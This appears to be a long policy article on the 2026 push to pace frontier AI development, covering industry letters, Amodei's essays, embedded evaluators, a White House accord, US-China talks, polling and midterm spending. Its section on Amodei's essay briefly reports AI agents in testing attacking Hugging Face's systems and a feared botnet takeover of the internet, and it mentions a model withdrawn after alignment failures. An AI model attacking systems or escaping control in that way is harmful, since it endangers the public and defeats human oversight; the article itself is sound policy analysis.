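American competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products may be illegally restraining trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised this problem in June, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Concern for safety may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work.

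### The employees' letter

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, 12 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web, and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, thezvi reports.

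The signatories presented delay as a means to a better future. In a sentence quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), they wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to realise AI's potential. The time would be for dealing with emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight.

They asked for US support only for tools to pace "automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI systems. They also used the words "may" and "option", which avoided a promise to use the tools. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the regulatory climate might explain it. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own after officials assessed its abilities. Those measures restricted access to finished models,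 but companies could keep training new ones in the meantime.

The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed the complaints that quickly followed, including that the signatories were virtue signalling and that it was odd to ask Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. The second complaint is only partly fair, because the companies face a prisoner's dilemma in which each can stop only its own work. But the chief executives who signed could have promised to pause if their rivals did, as the hunger striker Michaël Trazzi had been asking since the previous September.

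### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for mandatory testing and for government power to block releases, but not for slower development.

He gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was his alarm at the July attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Anthropic and others had experienced similar but less severe incidents, so he urged every leading company to act as if the attack had been its own.

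His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, examine how it trains models and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
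3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. That step makes promises easier to verify, but it doesn't require the company to slow down. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought regulation covering every leading American developer would work best, with voluntary standards in place until laws could be passed.

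Most of his competitors responded warmly. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella liked the idea of evaluators but did not want a handful of organisations to control oversight.

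Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would not address either of Amodei's reasons for slowing down, because a model can speed up AI research inside the company that built it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

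But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that a company without confidence in a product's safety should not release it (ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). Huang's position leaves each company to judge the safety of its own products and gives no reason to control the speed of the whole industry.

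### Evaluators inside the companies

On 18 September Anthropic announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly, though it said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

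The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" and have no other significant business with AI companies. Accenture would struggle to meet that standard because it formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses use Anthropic's models.

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July attack, says it takes no money from AI companies. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by mid-October six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Other evaluators have less freedom,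 and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praised the original promise but thought the companies had not given the full employee-like access it described. Even so, outsiders now work inside Anthropic with the right to publish criticism, which is the most concrete result of the September essay.

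### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists Huang, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI among the signatories.

Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees everything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. None of these measures limits how fast a company can improve its models.

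Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In *AI #188*, thezvi read the accord more hopefully, as giving the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards. Federal prosecutors probably won't challenge meetings that the president has encouraged. But his signature doesn't change competition law, and states or private companies could still sue.

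An executive order issued the same day could make the shared-goal argument harder to explain. It required officials to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If the government uses the term for ordinary AI, such as spam filters, a campaign to ban superintelligence could sound like a campaign to ban ordinary AI too.

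### The November proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out what a federal law should contain. The September steps had left a possible speed limit to negotiation, but he now wanted Congress to legislate one.

| Text | Main request or promise | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | US support for building pacing tools | None yet |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Evaluators now, agreed limits later | Only after others agree |
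| White House accord, September | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None |
| Amodei's second essay, November | A law on risk assessment, testing, evaluators and pacing | If Congress passes it |

The speed limits in Amodei's outline are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. thezvi supported all the principles he had discussed but doubted that they were strong enough. For example, a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed very little.

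### Whether the rules would protect the companies

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in *The American Conservative*, argues that pacing would create a cartel because rich companies can afford heavy regulation and new ones can't, which would protect Anthropic from competition. The article also questions METR's independence because a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, one of METR's funders, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

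Critics can also point to Anthropic's commercial position. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* says its valuation could exceed $2 trillion. Alberto thinks other companies will find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a limit that kept companies in their current positions would benefit those two. Warnings about a product's power might also attract investors, although a real speed limit could reduce the profits they expect.

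Many Americans were suspicious of the companies even before the letter and the essay. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published in July, reports a June survey of 1,690 American adults. In the survey, 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally and 33% weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, nearly two-thirds said the rules were mainly for the companies' benefit.

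People still supported regulation despite this suspicion, and they seem to want strict rules set by someone outside the industry. In the same Verasight survey, 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release, and 49% thought the government should have the final say in safety disputes, compared with 16% who chose the companies.

Legislators can reduce the harm to small competitors by exempting them. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules, and he wants companies to remain liable when they carelessly cause harm. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for such a law and for immunity from that liability.

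But what a company lobbies for may differ from what its chief executive writes. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In *AI #191*, thezvi judged it similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act, but weaker. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quotes Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, who observed in 2023 that OpenAI had asked for regulation of future systems but not of anything it was already selling.

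### Whether anyone is slowing down

"Pacing" is vague enough for people to support it while expecting different things. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". *The New Indian Express* similarly argued that limiting the speed of self-improvement requires a way to measure it, which nobody has built. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

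AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a more precise definition, which is to control when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. An inspector could check compliance if someone had set the level and designed a test for it.

OpenAI has proposed one possible speedometer. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, in November it published figures on how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, and invited other companies to do the same. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

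$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pieces of text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If the model gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so governments or companies could in principle limit how far it falls each year.

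This would cover only part of the problem, because developers also improve models after pretraining, for instance by rewarding them for finishing long tasks. That can make an agent much more capable without changing its pretraining score. Companies would also have to use the same test text, because some text is easier to predict.

The record of voluntary promises is another reason for doubt. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models become more dangerous, and the company once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that won't stop alone can sincerely want everyone to stop together. But Anthropic withdrew its own safety promise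 seven months before asking other companies to make new ones.

Amodei's second essay includes a looser version of the old pledge. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. thezvi saw no explanation of how the company would find that out.

There has been at least one delay. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-6.1 Astra model shortly before its planned release after finding alignment failures. By late November it had released Astra 6.2, and Google had released a new Gemini model. Three months is too short to judge the pace of the whole industry, but CNA reported in October that AI companies were presenting outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely "without slowing its development".

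### How much slowing the public wants

The AI Policy Institute's June poll shows how much the answer depends on the question. These are its main results:

| Question | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Agree or disagree that smarter-than-human AI should wait until companies can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% |

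A campaigner could cite the last row to claim that 82% of voters want to hold back superintelligence, and a company could cite the second row to claim that only 21% do. Both figures are accurate and compatible with each other.

The first three rows are consistent with a public that prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation. If the same people answered both questions about a ban, at least 66 + 63 − 100 = 29% of them held both preferences. The 63% therefore includes many people who would choose standards if they could. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets the 63% more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition.

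The 82% agreed with a statement milder than the ban in the second row. That ban was temporary, but it would have covered every system more powerful than today's until research proved it safe, so it would have stopped the next ordinary upgrade. The statement about control applied only to AI smarter than humans, so someone who thinks such systems are still years away could agree with it and reject the ban. The standards option also required companies to prevent AI from evading human control, so its supporters may have thought it already met the statement's condition. At least 48% of respondents (82 + 66 − 100) agreed with the statement and chose standards over a ban. People's tendency to agree with any survey statement may also account for some of the 82%.

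The institute wrote the questions and campaigns for the policy that won. Its standards option named specific protections, while the "no regulation" option left users responsible for illegal activity, which few people would find reassuring. Required reviews beat the more moderate alternative of voluntary reviews by 65% to 22%. The institute did attach the strongest objection to each option and publish the full wording, so readers can judge the questions.

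The poll's respondents came from opt-in panels, and its stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't cover any bias from recruiting this way. Concern about AI in this poll rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. The AP-NORC survey, which used a randomly recruited panel, found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The surveys differed in their questions and populations, but such a large reversal is a reason to be careful with either result.

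CBS News polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, days after Amodei's essay, and found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Earlier polls also found support for slower development. In 2023, 72% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that they wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, Vox reported. In a 2025 poll described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress.

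## The objection that slowing down hands the lead to China

Many opponents of slowing down AI accept that it carries risks, but say that if the US slowed down, China would keep building it and overtake the US. Most polls on slowing AI don't mention other countries.

### The objection at its strongest

If American companies stopped for two years and Chinese companies didn't, China might have better tools for breaking into computer systems, designing weapons and running its economy. If AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead could grow until the US had no way to catch up. The world wouldn't be any safer from loss of control, because the Chinese systems would be just as hard to align. The developers who had stopped out of caution would also have less say in how people used the technology. Katja Grace, who disagrees with the argument, summed it up in an essay for TIME: if a safer laboratory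 pauses, everyone's future may depend on a more reckless one.

When Xi Jinping, China's leader, visited Washington in September 2026, he called for AI to remain "under human control", while President Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulation (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has since argued that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Some people who want a slowdown, including Dario Amodei, share part of the worry about China.

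The objection is strongest against a pause or ban that one country adopts alone. It is much weaker against safety tests that delay a model by a few weeks, and it hardly applies to a promise to stop only if every rival stops too.

### Two versions of the race

Whether a country should race depends on what it expects to gain. In an invented example, the US and China can each hold back or race. Getting ahead is worth 10 points and falling behind is worth 0. If both hold back, they share the benefits and get 6 each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 5.

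| No risk of disaster | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 6, China 6 | US 0, China 10 |
| US races | US 10, China 0 | US 5, China 5 |

Each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, so they face the same prisoner's dilemma as the AI companies. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a classic nuclear arms race has this structure but criticizes people for taking for granted that the AI race does too.

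Now suppose that if either country races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs both of them 40 points. A country that races alone can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. The other results change in the same way:

| 20% risk of disaster | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 6, China 6 | US −8, China 0 |
| US races | US 0, China −8 | US −4, China −4 |

If China holds back, the US should now hold back too, because 6 is better than 0. But if China races, the US should still race, since −4 is better than −8. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, and neither gains by cheating, but each needs to be confident that the other will hold back. If the US thinks China will do so with probability $q$, restraint is the better choice when

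$$6q - 8(1-q) > -4(1-q)$$

which means when $q$ is above 40%.

In her essay for TIME, Grace compared the situation with AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because someone clumsier might sprint first.

More surprisingly, a spreadsheet model in her 2022 essay on slowing down includes a scenario in which working only on safety is better than racing, even though it cuts your chance of winning from 50% to zero. In that scenario, the rival puts everything into speed and nothing into safety, and an AI system that nobody has aligned has only a 7% chance of causing doom. Working only on safety is still better because half of the benefit of your safety work also goes to the rival, and a rival's victory with some safety is better than your own victory with none.

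That result relies on the rival using your research, which a government in a hurry might not do. Grace concluded from her models only that the right speed was unclear and depended heavily on the assumptions. The second table can give a similar answer, though. If two racing countries are more likely to cause a disaster than one, and the risk with both racing is above about 29%, the US does better to hold back even while China races.

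People often reply that AI developers are plainly racing and say so themselves. Grace (2026) calls this a fair response in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, but argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

### What decides between them

The first thing to settle is the chance of disaster. In the example, racing against a restrained rival stops paying once the risk $p$ satisfies

$$10(1-p) - 40p < 6$$

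or when $p$ is above 8%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% therefore sees a prisoner's dilemma, and someone who puts it at 20% sees an assurance game. Much of the disagreement about China is really the older disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

But a person can accept the 20% and still want to race if they think losing to China would be almost as bad as the disaster. Suppose falling behind means losing 30 points instead of none, because the winner would dominate the loser permanently. The US would then need to be about 73% sure that China would show restraint, up from 40%. This seems to me the hardest version of the objection to answer, because evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't refute it.

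A country that slows down alone can also gain no more extra time for safety than the length of its lead before its rival catches up. If the US is six months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues as before, China catches up after 12 months. The US does six months' worth of work in that time, so it gains six extra months for safety. If the US stops completely, China catches up after six months, and the gain is the same.

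Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so the US would need either a lead that long or some restraint from China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the US is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind," but he is referring to chips. If Chinese developers learn partly from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the US lead would last longer than its current size suggests.

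Verification matters mainly in the assurance game, where inspections would make each side more confident that the other was holding back. They would also limit the harm from cheating, because a country that discovered it early could resume racing before it fell far behind. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections would work only alongside penalties, and the same is true for companies.

### The talks of autumn 2026

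Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had already held a first dialogue on AI when Xi arrived in Washington. On 25 September the White House announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of the technology and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's announcement, which is almost identical but says "AI" where the White House says "SI", for "super intelligence".

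An incident channel doesn't require much trust, because a government whose companies have lost control of an AI agent has its own reasons to warn the other side, which might otherwise mistake the result for an attack. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set one up, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

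Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. This goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, the new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult, since an air strike looks the same from outside whether or not an officer approved it.

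On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, but notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. He has also said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Four days before Trump's remark, his administration tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Chip controls create a dilemma for people who want a slowdown, because a longer American lead would give US developers more time to be careful, but the controls may also convince China's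 leaders that the US intends to win the race.

The talks are evidence against the claim that China won't discuss AI safety. They are little evidence of whether China would slow down, because neither government has publicly proposed a limit on what its companies may build. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He could be wrong if the "joint guardrails" include anything that inspectors can check.

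### How the public weighs safety against the lead

In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered American voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant "potentially" ceding the lead. Republicans were more divided than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm's February poll of 1,741 voters didn't ask about China, but it may help explain the result. In it, 70% expected AI to change their lives within five years, and more of them expected the change to be negative than positive. People who expect AI to make their lives worse may feel they have little to lose by letting another country lead.

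The wording probably also raised support for stricter rules. "Potentially" makes the loss sound uncertain, and stricter rules are a milder measure than a pause. If a poll asked whether the US should halt AI development for two years even if the Chinese army got superintelligence first, a majority might well say no, and many of them could still support stricter rules without contradicting themselves.

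A search found no published poll in which most Americans chose speed over safety because of China. In the Fox News poll that mentioned China, only 2 in 10 voters favoured rapid development. The closest to a counterexample is Change Research's own March 2025 poll, in which most voters wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's AI development. But most also preferred stricter rules at home, even if those rules made American companies less competitive. A politician could quote either finding. Swartz concludes that voters want both the lead and safety, but choose safety when they have to pick one.

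Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people in other countries have similar preferences. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each feature affected the choice. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

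On average, people chose the proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. People in China also chose safety more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072).

Americans had no clear preference between international and national rules, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and people in the other five countries preferred international ones. Joint restraint would depend most on the US and China, whose publics were the least enthusiastic about international rules. But nobody in the experiment had to choose between a treaty and losing a race. The proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, and didn't mention superintelligence or a rival country. Support for international rules was strongest for military AI, where Trump and Xi have also reportedly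 found some common ground.

### The super PACs and the midterms

The best-funded opposition to strict AI rules in the US is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It wants a single national framework instead of varying state laws. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the network has targeted candidates who want more guardrails, and that critics say those guardrails could cede growth to China.

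Public First, its main rival, supports candidates who favour stricter oversight. It has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. AI companies and their investors therefore financed much of the spending on both sides. These figures for the November 2026 midterms come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

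| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't mean its money was more effective. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. The losing candidates included Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points.

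The network's biggest success came in June, when Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. His supporters at Public First had spent almost twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future, so money alone can't explain the result. The advertisements in such races often weren't about AI. Some attacked Bores for his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies the US immigration authorities. Voters persuaded by those advertisements weren't expressing a view on AI rules or on China.

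The victory also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. According to The Intercept's analysis of federal records, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races (HR NEWS (2026), *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The Intercept linked the retreat to the unpopularity of AI and data centres. Leading the Future says it concentrated on primaries because spending there was more effective (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*).

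Supporters of stricter rules gained some experienced allies in Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law, both won House seats. But party probably mattered more than either network's support. Democrats did well across the country, including where AI was a minor issue, and several Republicans backed by a committee linked to Public First lost.

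Donors can't be sure of getting the policies they want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. He later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who is sponsoring the House bill to ban superintelligence, wants the new Democratic majority there to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Even if the House passed his bill, it would still have to pass the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Most legislation in the Senate needs 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so opponents of AI regulation need only 41 senators to block a bill. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out the 60-vote requirement after the election.
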